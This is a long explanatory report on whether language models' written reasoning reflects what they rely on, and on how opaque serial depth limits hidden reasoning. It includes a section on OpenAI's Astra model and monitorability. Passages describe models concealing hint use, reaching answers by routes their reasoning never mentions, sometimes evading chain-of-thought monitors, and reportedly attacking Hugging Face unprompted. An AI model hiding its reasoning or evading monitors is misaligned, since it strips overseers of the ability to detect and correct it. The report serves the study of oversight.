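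| Steps checked together | Verdict | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | Valid | Step 4 is valid |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Invalid | Step 3 is wrong, since 1 and 2 are valid |
| 2, 3 and 4 | None, because the checker ran out of time | Nothing |

A group of steps that passes clears all its steps at once. A failed group identifies the faulty step only if all the others are known to be valid. If neither step 2 nor step 3 had a verdict, the failure wouldn't show which was wrong.

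For large networks, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik derived formulas for the share of claims that remain undecided, and showed how reliable the checkers must be to bring it below a target. Their main results assume that:

- checkers may fail to give a verdict but never give a wrong one
- failures are independent
- the groups overlap without forming many short loops
- every claim belongs to at least two groups.

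They also proved that adding the right extra groups removes every small cluster of claims that would otherwise stay undecided.

So the overlap reduces the number of undecided claims, while the assumptions rule out false verdicts. A proof checker can meet the first condition if the translation is right. Models acting as checkers don't meet it, since even the better ones pass some wrong steps. They also tend to share mistakes, which breaks the second condition. No arrangement of groups would have found the missing invoice, because none of the claims mentioned it.

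### Readable parts and a readable whole

Supporters of factored cognition accept that readable parts don't automatically make a readable whole, but they argue that engineers can combine parts in a readable way and often do. Chip factories have billions of components, and the kernel of the Linux operating system has tens of millions of lines of code. Nobody holds all of either system in mind, but people can look up any part and see how it connects to the rest.

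DecoVal provides some evidence for this view. One of its examples is a query about orders smaller than 20% of the average for the same part. If the query omits "for the same part", it still looks plausible as a whole. The mistake is easier to see when the query is split into blocks, because the block that calculates the threshold for a part doesn't take a part as input. Zhang, Roy and Yang found that 20 students who knew the query language caught 91% of errors with blocks and 36% with whole queries, and rejected no correct queries when they used blocks. The difference is large, but the study is small, and the percentages probably represent 10 and 4 errors out of 11. Lim and colleagues had found no such benefit from splitting ordinary solutions into sub-problems. DecoVal's blocks may work better because they describe exactly what each input contains.

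The comparison with engineering is limited, though, because engineers have specifications and tests, and faults in a kernel or a factory show up in use. When a model breaks a single question into steps, that breakdown has no similar history of testing and use. Barnes and Christiano also doubted that people can spell out all useful knowledge in steps that others can check. Concepts and instincts built up over many cases may justify an expert in being 90% confident in an answer, even if the expert can't write an argument of reasonable length that a layperson could check step by step.

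Checking the whole solution helps even when its parts are readable. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a search for errors that starts with the full solution, then repeatedly splits the text in two and searches each piece. The first search can reveal problems with the overall argument, and the later ones focus on particular claims. Repeated searches of the full solution found still more errors.

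## Does the written state show what the model relied on?

A checker can test whether written reasoning is valid, but not whether the model used it. Suppose someone sends the three invoices to a single model with the remark "I think we're over the limit". The model could write out all four results correctly and still have decided on "over the limit" because of the remark. The reasoning would be valid and the verdict right, but the reasoning would not be faithful, and it would be a poor guide to what the model will do next month, when the remark may be wrong.

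Reasoning can also be faithful but invalid. In the pipeline's log, worker 2's figure of 185.10 USD was wrong, but it did determine the total that followed. *RFEval* (2026) tested reasoning models by giving them deliberately faulty reasoning, and found no reliable link between accuracy and faithfulness after allowing for differences between models and tasks.

Nobody can settle the matter just by reading the record. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines two extremes, for a question e₁ and a written step e₂:

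```
stepwise reasoning:    answer = f₂(e₂), whatever e₁ is
skip-step reasoning:   answer = f(e₁),  whatever e₂ is
```

Here f₂ computes the answer from the written step, and f computes it from the question. Both kinds of model give the same answer when the step is correct, so their answers differ only if someone changes it. For example, if a researcher changes the total from 261.50 USD to 231.50 USD, a stepwise model outputs that the invoices are within the limit, while a skip-step model still outputs that they are over it.

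### Three tests

Researchers mostly use three tests, each of which changes something and looks at what happens to the answer:

- In a truncation test, they cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer. If the model already gives its eventual answer after the first line, it probably didn't need the rest.
- In a corruption test, they insert a mistake into one step. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.
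- In a bias test, they add something to the prompt that favours one answer, such as the user's opinion. If the answer moves and the reasoning never mentions the opinion, the reasoning has left out a cause.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of the third kind. Researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4. The researchers traced its activations and found that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value led to 4.

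The first two tests are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, a model can often reach the same answer in several ways. In one test, deleting the line "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why √144 is 12 did not change the answer, since the model could also recall the fact directly. Second, an edited chain of thought may be unlike anything the model would write. If the answer then changes, the cause could be either the missing step or the unusual text.

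### The 2023 experiment

Reppert and colleagues had argued that separate calls make reasoning part of the causal chain. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested this at Anthropic. They compared three methods. The first was an ordinary chain of thought. In the second, chain-of-thought decomposition, the model wrote subquestions and answered them one after another within a single reply. The third, factored decomposition, works as follows:

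1. The model reads the question and its answer options and writes a list of subquestions. A subquestion can refer to the answer of another.
2. A separate call answers each subquestion that doesn't depend on an unanswered one. This call sees the subquestion, but not the original question or the other subquestions.
3. The model receives the answers and updates the list. It can fill in references, reword subquestions or drop them.
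4. The second and third stages repeat until the model signals that it has enough information.
5. A final call reads the original question together with all the subquestions and their answers, and picks an option.

For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model generated questions about when each band formed. Two separate calls returned 1996 and 2004, and the final call compared the years.

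The model shared its base with Claude 1.3, an Anthropic model of the time. It answered 300 questions from each of four sets: HotpotQA and StrategyQA, whose questions need several facts, OpenBookQA, on elementary science, and TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions. All the figures are averages over the four sets:

| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
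| Right answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to truncation | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy under bias (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

For the truncation score, the researchers cut the reasoning after each step and plotted how often the model already gave the same answer as it did with its full reasoning. The score is the area between that curve and 100%, so it would be zero if cutting the reasoning never changed the answer. For the corruption test, the model itself added a mistake to one step and then rewrote everything after it.

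Factored decomposition did best on all three measures of faithfulness but lost about four points of accuracy. The drawback of sensitivity to mistakes is that if the record controls the answer, an error in the record also reaches the answer, so checkers matter more in a faithful pipeline.

The bias figures average two quite different tests. In one, the correct option was "A" in every worked example in the prompt. In the other, the user suggested a wrong answer. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

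| Bias | No written reasoning | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "A" | −7.1 | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| User's suggestion | −16.6 | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |

The three methods differed little on the first test, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues attributed the 2.1-point gain to noise. Nearly all the difference came from the user's suggestion, which the model never mentioned in any of the reasoning they examined. The model was more likely to follow the suggestion when it wrote out its reasoning in one context than when it answered immediately. Chain-of-thought decomposition did worst, although its subquestions and answers look just like those of the factored version. The format alone gave no protection, so the factored version's protection must have come from its separate contexts.

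Isolation works because a worker asked when Paramore formed isn't shown the user's opinion on the main question. But the model that chooses the subquestions is shown it, and may choose only subquestions whose answers would support it. The final call also includes the opinion, and the model may ignore answers that don't fit. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that the answers sometimes supported several options, and that the model then picked one without giving a reason. In the invoice check, the user's opinion couldn't reach the last worker, but it could influence a model that decides which invoices to include.

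Nobody appears to have repeated this three-way comparison on current models, so its exact figures describe only the models of 2023. The gap might now be smaller if newer models are harder to sway, or larger because a current worker can reason at length before it answers a subquestion, whereas the 2023 workers answered directly. Outside researchers would struggle to rerun the chain-of-thought part on the leading models because their makers hide the raw text. They could still truncate and corrupt a pipeline's record, which is an advantage of keeping state outside the model.

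### Hints that reasoning models don't mention

Models that reason at length before answering still don't always mention what influenced their answers. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers put an answer in the prompt and the model used it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged this about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a different study, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned such hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) reports that on difficult science questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89% of the time and a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 did so 54% of the time. The rates vary too much with the model and the hint for a single figure to describe how faithful reasoning models are.

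Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test because a chain of thought condenses a large computation into a few sentences, so one that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. In three small open models, the test labelled at least 80% of the relevant chains unfaithful. When they replaced those chains with three dots, the answer changed in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting, so the reasoning had mattered even though it didn't mention the hint.

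They also sampled more chains for each question. With the hint "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is…", one model had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in the formatting, more attempts barely raised the chance of a mention. These results show that a chain still has some value when it omits a hint. They are less reassuring for someone inspecting a pipeline, who has only one record and can't tell whether it is one that mentions the hint.

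A model's chain of thought can fail to reveal what an observer is looking for even when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found such cases when testing Qwen3-8B on three hard datasets. These cases contradict the common defence that written reasoning is only uninformative when the model didn't need it.

Checking the steps can expose some of these hidden influences. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models under pressure from a user's opinion often defended it with contradictions, calculation errors or one-sided arguments. A step checker might catch the first two, but it would pass a one-sided argument made of true statements.

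OpenAI considers faithfulness stricter than useful monitoring requires, and hard or impossible to measure. It aims instead for monitorability, which requires only that an observer can tell what the model is doing. For example, a chain of thought that leaves out 2 × 2 = 4 doesn't fully describe the computation, but any reader who knows that fact can follow it. This aim is sensible for someone watching for misconduct, but less helpful to someone who treats the text as the reason for a decision, as many do. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that used chains of thought. In 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 on medicine, the main claims depended on the text reflecting the model's internal computation.

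### Dependence between steps

The tests so far treat reasoning as one block or change one step at a time. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure what every step depends on. A strong language model first reads the finished reasoning and identifies, for each step Aᵢ, the smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows. They call this set σ(Aᵢ). If q is the question, the dependence of a step on earlier ones has two parts:

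```
faithful:     D₂ = I(Aᵢ ; σ(Aᵢ) | q)
unfaithful:   D₁ = I(Aᵢ ; all other earlier steps | q, σ(Aᵢ))
```

I(X ; Y | Z) is the information that Y gives about X to someone who already knows Z. In practice, the researchers compare the model's predictions of a step when it sees all the earlier steps, only the supporting ones, or none. The unfaithfulness of a whole solution is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂), where D₁ and D₂ are each summed over all the steps and the answer.

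In the invoice check, the verdict follows from the total and the limit. If a model does the whole task in one reply and its verdict still depends on the euro subtotal once the total is known, the subtotal affects the verdict in a way that doesn't appear in the written reasoning.

The second dimension is efficiency, the share of dependence that belongs to steps leading to the answer. If a model builds one step on another but never uses the result, those steps are faithful but inefficient.

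To test the measure, the researchers gave Qwen3-30B private information and told it not to mention this in its reasoning. When they told it that an expert endorsed its earlier answer, the unfaithfulness of the answer step rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems, from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder set, and from 5.5% to 7.7% on factual questions. A private outline of the solution instead raised the unfaithfulness of the whole chain, most clearly on the factual questions, from 26.0% to 32.8%. The measure therefore rose where it should have, though often only slightly.

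The model tended to have lower confidence in unfaithful answers, but these were not consistently more likely to be wrong. Training against unfaithfulness had little effect. On the easier mathematics problems, ordinary training on correct solutions raised the unfaithfulness of a smaller Qwen model from 17.3% to 19.8%. With the best of the new training methods, it still rose to 18.3%.

Both parts of the measure take the question as known, so neither counts what a step draws directly from the question. Jia and colleagues concentrate on that shortcut. For a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A, they require three things:

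```
sufficiency:    H(A | C) is low        (the reasoning points clearly to the answer)
completeness:   I(P ; A | C) ≈ 0       (the prompt adds almost nothing more)
necessity:      changing C changes A
```

H(A | C) is a reader's remaining uncertainty about the answer after reading only the reasoning. An unmentioned hint breaks the second condition, because the prompt contains information about the answer that the reasoning lacks.

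A pipeline can meet some of these conditions by design. If the controller gives a worker only the earlier results that its step needs, the worker can't depend on the others, and D₁ is zero for that step. If the controller also leaves out the original question, the worker can't use the question as a shortcut. Neither guarantee applies to the unseen computation inside the call.

### Is the text only a trace?

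Wang (2026) takes a more radical view in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, arguing that researchers should by default look for a model's reasoning in its changing activations and treat the text as a partial report. He compares this with two rival explanations of why chains of thought help, one based on the written content and the other on extra computation of any kind.

Each rival explanation has some evidence for it. On some tasks, meaningless filler text gives much of the benefit of written reasoning, which supports the computation view, though GPT-3 got no such benefit from blanks in EleutherAI's early experiment. But extra computation doesn't explain why researchers can sometimes predict from a model's activations whether its answer will be right before the model has written the relevant reasoning. It also doesn't explain why adjusting a few internal features can improve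 reasoning without any written steps.

Wang also compared the three explanations experimentally on three models. For each he used a family of methods, which changed the written reasoning, changed the activations or added computation, and he compared them at equal cost:

| Task | Best family | Lead over the next best, in points |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Activations | 1.9 |
| Questions with an enforced search plan | Written reasoning | 2.3 |
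| Competition mathematics | More computation | 3.4 |
| Programming | No clear winner | 0.6 |

In school mathematics, corrupting the text while preserving the relevant activations did 4.9 points less damage than disrupting the activations while preserving the text. When the model had to follow a written search plan, disrupting the activations did 1.9 points less damage than corrupting the text.

The leads are small, and Wang decided in advance which kind of task each dataset represented, so the results only modestly support a general claim about reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also argue that long chains of dependent steps must pass through text, which would limit how much reasoning can stay latent. Wang makes an exception that is important for pipelines. He accepts that written steps can carry the reasoning when the system makes success depend on them, as when a solver or program takes them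 as input.

### When the answer has to follow from the record

A designer may not need a faithful account of how the workers reasoned. If a program computes the answer from entries that checkers have accepted, the answer depends on those entries, however the workers produced them. A worker may have guessed 181.50 or worked backwards from a hint, but the figure still had to pass its check.

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, show why a program should do the last step. They had twelve open models write a structured record and then an answer that followed from it by a fixed rule. In one task, the record listed which points a student's chemistry answer had covered, and the score was the weighted sum. In another, the record traced the variables in a short program, and the answer was the program's output. The researchers then edited the record and asked for the answer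 again. "Before" is how often the original answer matched the model's own record, and "both" is how often the answers matched before and after the edit:

| Model | Grading, before | Grading, both | Code, before | Code, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 64% | 60% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85% | 75% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83% | 70% | 74% | 16% |

The largest model was the most consistent on code until someone edited the record, and then it almost always failed to follow the edit. It still had the program in its context, so it could work out the output from that. One might defend the models on the ground that many of the edits were errors, which a careful reader should reject. But the models were generally even less likely to follow an edit that corrected their own mistake. (Those were cases they had already got wrong, so they may have been harder.)

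Telling the models to treat the record as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" gave small and uneven improvements. Having the model pass the record to a program that applied the rule worked better. In tests with eight models, the gap between the two measures then mostly fell below three points. Somov and colleagues conclude that the models had often struggled to apply the rule, while on code the stronger ones had bypassed the record. The program removed both problems, although some small models still copied the record incorrectly. The workers' own reasoning may not have become more faithful, since the program made the record the only source of the answer.

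Where the last step needs a model, the designer can choose how much to limit its access to the question. Jia and colleagues blocked the direct path from prompt to answer only during training, which made shortcuts more visible in the reasoning. *CASE* (2026) blocks that path while the model writes its answer, but the model can still use activations it formed while writing the reasoning, when it could see the question. Those activations may carry information that the text lacks. A separate call that receives only the text does not have them. *TRUE* (2026) tests explanations this way and counts one as trustworthy only if a separate system can carry out its steps and reach the right answer without seeing the problem.

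A model can also write a program as its answer. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) applies this to puzzles in which a model sees a few pairs of grids and must infer the rule that turns one into the other. Anyone can run the program on the examples and see how it produces each grid. The program doesn't show why the model chose that rule over another that fits the same examples, and the choice matters if the two rules give different results on a new grid.

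A similar gap remains in any pipeline where a model decides what to ask. Suppose a user remarks that a medical trial probably had no placebo, and the controller then asks only about paragraphs that never mention one. Every answer can be true, and a program can combine them correctly, but the remark has determined the verdict. A designer can test for this by running the pipeline several times with the remark and several times with its opposite, then comparing the subquestions. If the subquestions differ more between the two groups than within each group, the remark has influenced which ones the model chose, even if no step mentions it.

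## How much reasoning can a model do inside one step, unseen?

A pipeline's designer decides what a worker reads and what it passes on. In between, the worker computes in its activations, and the record shows only the output. If a worker could plan at length in its activations, a readable record would give an inspector little protection. Korbak and colleagues had argued that a Transformer can't do this, because long series of dependent steps have to pass through written text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind made this argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computation that a system can do between two readable points.

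The measure counts only serial work, in which each operation needs the result of the one before. A network does billions of operations for each token, but it does most of them in parallel, and parallel operations can't replace a long serial chain.

### The longest path between readable points

To find the depth, a researcher treats the whole system as a circuit. Numbers travel along wires to gates, and each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a simple function to one. The calculation works like this:

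1. Draw the computation as one circuit, including every place where one model's output becomes another's input.
2. Mark the points that people can read, such as the prompt and each written token.
3. From each readable point, trace the wires back until every path reaches another readable point.
4. Count the gates on the longest of these paths.

Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the depth of the shallowest one of reasonable size. Without the size limit, any function would look shallow because a giant lookup table could compute it. Nobody can search all possible circuits, so researchers calculate the depth of one circuit and report it as an upper bound.

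The paper's example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Adding four numbers takes two rounds because a gate adds only two at a time. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply, apply ReLU | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add four numbers, apply ReLU | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
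| Output | Multiply, add four numbers | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Whole network | | 9 |

If people could read the values in the first hidden layer, the longest unreadable stretch would fall to 7. Widening the network increases its depth much less than its number of weights. With 4,000 neurons in each hidden layer, each sum would take 12 rounds and the total depth would be 29. That is about three times the original depth, with over 600,000 times as many weights.

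Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They counted the input and output tokens as readable. T is the length of the text in tokens:

| Model | Upper bound on depth | At the maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 · log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 · log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 · log₂ T | 8,754 |
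| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, and doubling the length of its text adds 20 to the bound. The researchers also wrote a program that does the calculation in seconds and gives figures about 28% higher. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the program gave 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The two models used a similar number of parameters per token, but the comparison is rough because the mixture-of-experts model also had fewer layers.

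These figures count operations, and a single line of reasoning may take hundreds of them. Even so, a depth of several thousand allows a lot of unseen work. In exact arithmetic, the invoice check takes four operations in sequence, and adding up a thousand invoices takes only ten rounds of parallel addition. A network needs far more operations because it works with written digits, but a model could plausibly do the whole check without writing anything.

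A Transformer's low depth should rule out long chains of dependent reasoning within one step. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems can be solved reasonably fast, but not by shallow circuits. One example is planning a series of actions whose results are partly random. A Transformer should therefore have to write down some of its work to solve large problems of this kind.

### How depth grows with the design

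Some designs can pass results on by unreadable routes that a standard Transformer lacks. In the table below, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the size of the activation vectors and C the number of latent reasoning steps:

| Design | What can pass on without being readable | Growth in depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | Activations within the computation of one token | L · (log T + log D) |
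| Recurrent network | A hidden state that moves from token to token | (L + T) · log D |
| Latent chain of thought | Activations that go back into the first layer in place of tokens | L · C · (log T + log D) |
| Persistent unreadable memory | Stored activations that later runs read and rewrite | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

The formulas leave out constant factors, so they are better for comparing growth than for calculating exact figures. With 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the first formula gives 1,740 and the second about 1.6 million. A latent chain of thought with 1,000 steps gives 1.74 million. The last design has no limit because each run can read a stored result, work on it further and save it again.

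Some recurrent designs have less serial depth than they appear to have. Mamba, for example, normally passes a hidden state from token to token, but a mathematically equivalent calculation can run in parallel. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines depth by the shallowest equivalent circuit, so Mamba counts as only moderately deeper than a comparable Transformer.

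### When external state limits hidden reasoning

The calls in a pipeline together form one large circuit. If only readable text passes between them, every path from one call to the next goes through a readable point, so the pipeline's opaque serial depth is that of its deepest worker, however many calls the pipeline makes. The million-step run of Meyerson and colleagues therefore had no more opaque serial depth than a single call to the same model. According to Sheffield and colleagues, the same holds when agents summarise their context in text, keep written memories or send each other written messages.

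This protection requires the external state to be readable. If 1,000 workers each passed their activations to the next, the unreadable reasoning could be 1,000 times as deep as a single worker's. Hidden chains of thought cause a milder version of this problem. A customer who can't see a model's raw reasoning may have nothing to read until the call ends, even if the model generates thousands of reasoning tokens. Smaller steps help because the customer can read the output of each call.

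The text also has to be the only channel between steps. A model that passes on activations with its text counts as deep, because the longest path runs through the activations. Some models also carry unreadable information forward by adjusting their own weights while they work on a problem. A pipeline can have such a channel by accident, as when activations from an abandoned attempt stayed in a server's memory and changed later decisions.

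Even a pipeline that meets both conditions records only snapshots. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that a readable point shows part of a computation's state but not the method that produced it. The entry "181.50 USD" shows what worker 2 concluded, but not how. A chain of thought often explains more, because models learned to write from people who explained their reasoning.

### Which points count as readable?

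The depth depends greatly on which points in the computation count as interpretable, and the Google DeepMind definition leaves that choice to the user. The paper suggests two ways to decide. One is to test whether a person can answer questions about the computation from the information at that point, though in practice other models usually answer them. The other is to consider how training shaped the information there. A model that learned to imitate human writing will probably use words in their usual senses. Heavy training towards other goals weakens that assumption, and a model could in theory learn to hide information in ordinary-looking text.

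Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned the second approach into a rule. In their version, published in November 2026, a point counts as readable if it meets these requirements:

- The model first learned to produce material that people can understand at that point. This includes code, images and audio as well as text.
- Practically every token there got its meaning from that training, so activations and newly invented symbols don't qualify.
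- Developers haven't since changed the model so that the tokens stand for a different kind of data.

Training also must not send gradients back through the point. Gradients are the adjustments that training calculates by working back from later layers to earlier ones, and they could tune the point to suit the later layers even if people could no longer understand it.

The researchers call the result NLS depth, short for "Natural-Language-rooted node"-Separated depth. For a standard Transformer with L layers, activation vectors of size d and a text of S tokens, it is roughly

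```
L · (4 · ⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)
```

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 60 layers, d = 4,096 and S = 131,072, this is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. No open model that reasons in written text exceeds 17,000.

Because of the third requirement, the rule treats text from a natural language autoencoder as unreadable. Such an autoencoder is a pair of models, one that describes activations in words and one that rebuilds the activations from the description. If a designer put this pair between two workers, the record would be in English, but training would have shaped the text to carry activations, so the words might no longer mean what they appear to mean.

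Under this rule, tokens count as readable even if reinforcement learning (training by reward) garbles the model's chain of thought. The same is true if developers train the chain of thought to look good, or teach the model to do some steps internally instead of writing them out. Sheffield and colleagues accept these gaps because they want a measure that a developer can calculate before training, from the design and training plan alone. They recommend it as a supplement to direct tests of monitorability.

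NLS depth is an imperfect measure. It gives the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth because of long sequences of very small calculations, a result the researchers attribute to a flaw in their definition. If a pipeline's workers are already deeply recurrent, it also doesn't properly register a switch from written messages to messages made of activations, a change that matters for pipelines.

### DiffusionGemma and attempts to read latent reasoning

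Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma is a text diffusion model, which produces many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah point out that if the tokens after each round count as readable, such a model is no deeper than one round. If they don't, the depth is multiplied by the number of rounds.

Sheffield and colleagues treat a diffusion model's draft tokens as readable if the model passes nothing else between rounds, as with LLaDA and Dream. They class DiffusionGemma as deep because it also passes continuous latent values. Even for the token-only models, they suspect the drafts will be harder to follow than an ordinary chain of thought, because the whole text changes at once and the intermediate versions are likely to look garbled.

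*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, a 2026 Google DeepMind study that Sheffield and colleagues cite, argues that researchers can often work out what the latent values encode by analysing the network's internals. If such methods were reliable, the values could count as readable and the depth would shrink again. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that these methods can replace a written chain of thought, and predict that they will become less effective as models grow.

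Natural language autoencoders offer another way to read activations, by describing them in words. These descriptions are useful in research, but a person may not be able to understand a description even if the activations can be rebuilt from it accurately. The harder developers optimise for accurate rebuilding, the less reason there is to take the words at face value. An inspector can check a written record directly, but needs separate evidence that a translation of activations is right.

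### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with a technique called recurrent depth. The report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token. This gets more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model, but it also lets the model do more computation before it writes anything down.

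Looping doesn't always make a model deeper than others in use. Sheffield and colleagues explain that 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 layers run once. But further loops are easy to add, and depth grows in proportion to their number. In one variant, the loops share stored activations, so depth grows with the length of the text, much as in a recurrent network.

Safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt, who also co-wrote the NLS depth paper, wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Kahn (2026) reported in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models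 attacked Hugging Face on their own. Investigators worked out what happened partly by reading the models' chains of thought.

Several experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read any of the models' reasoning.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He didn't deny that Astra used recurrence, but said that the depth of its computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Pachocki had a stake in the matter beyond his job, since he had co-written the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that this paper had asked developers to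 evaluate monitorability and report the results.

Pachocki's statement rules out the worst fear, that Astra reasons in activations for thousands of steps, because such a model would be thousands of times as deep as GPT-4. The statement is less informative about how Astra differs from the model before it. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's previous models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If GPT-4 had a depth of 100, the previous model 60 and Astra 180, Pachocki's statement would be true and the depth would still have tripled in one generation. Even a doubling would take years of ordinary scaling. Outsiders can't check any of this because GPT-4's design is secret too, so Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies compare their models with one whose design is public.

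### What OpenAI's tests found

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found most leading models "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". OpenAI's later system card for Astra, a report on the model's safety tests, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it wrote there.

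In March 2026, OpenAI told 13 reasoning models how to write their chains of thought and measured how often they complied. Compliance rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. OpenAI took the low compliance as a good sign, since a model that can't control its reasoning text probably can't use it to mislead a monitor.

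*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes new figures from the system card for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. These figures can be compared with each other, but not directly with the March scores, which weren't limited to chains of that length.

In adversarial tests, Astra sometimes evaded monitors that saw only its chain of thought, while monitors that also saw its actions did much better. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text, and concluded that the risk may be largely limited to tasks Astra can do without written reasoning. Mowshowitz disagrees, because a model can write down harmless-looking parts of its work and leave the rest unwritten. He compares this to a revolutionary who keeps train times in a notebook that the secret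 police will read. Similarly, every entry in a pipeline's record may be accurate and readable without showing what the entries are for.

Researchers measure how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning by its time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that Astra had a horizon of about 30 minutes for mathematics without a chain of thought, well above the trend for earlier GPT models. The institute had little time for its tests and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. A separate analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, gives a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes and a wider possible range of 8 minutes to an hour.

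Even the low end of that range is a lot of reasoning for one unseen step. Depth sets only an upper limit, and models can get much better at reasoning within it. Open models have hardly become deeper since GPT-4, according to Sheffield and colleagues, yet newer models combine far more facts without writing out intermediate steps, as Greenblatt found with two-step questions.

### What makes models harder to monitor

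Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence, rather than to changes in architecture or direct training pressure on the chain of thought. Mowshowitz found this hard to believe because the drop was larger than past progress would suggest. He thought recurrent depth must have contributed. He also suspected the training data, which may now contain many descriptions of how AI companies monitor their models. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear, but think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

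In his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), published a few days after the system card, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was ["progressively diminishing"]() for several reasons.

 

OpenAI had kept its models' raw reasoning hidden from users since 2024, partly so that nobody would be tempted to train it to look good. In the system card, OpenAI also says it won't accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit", but it doesn't define the limit, as Gizmodo noted in *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

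In November, OpenAI published a broader study of the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues, 2026). It covered four parts of a model's development and used two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it controls the one it writes.

| Part of development | Effect |
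|---|---|
| Pretraining that lowers perplexity | Better reasoning without a chain of thought |
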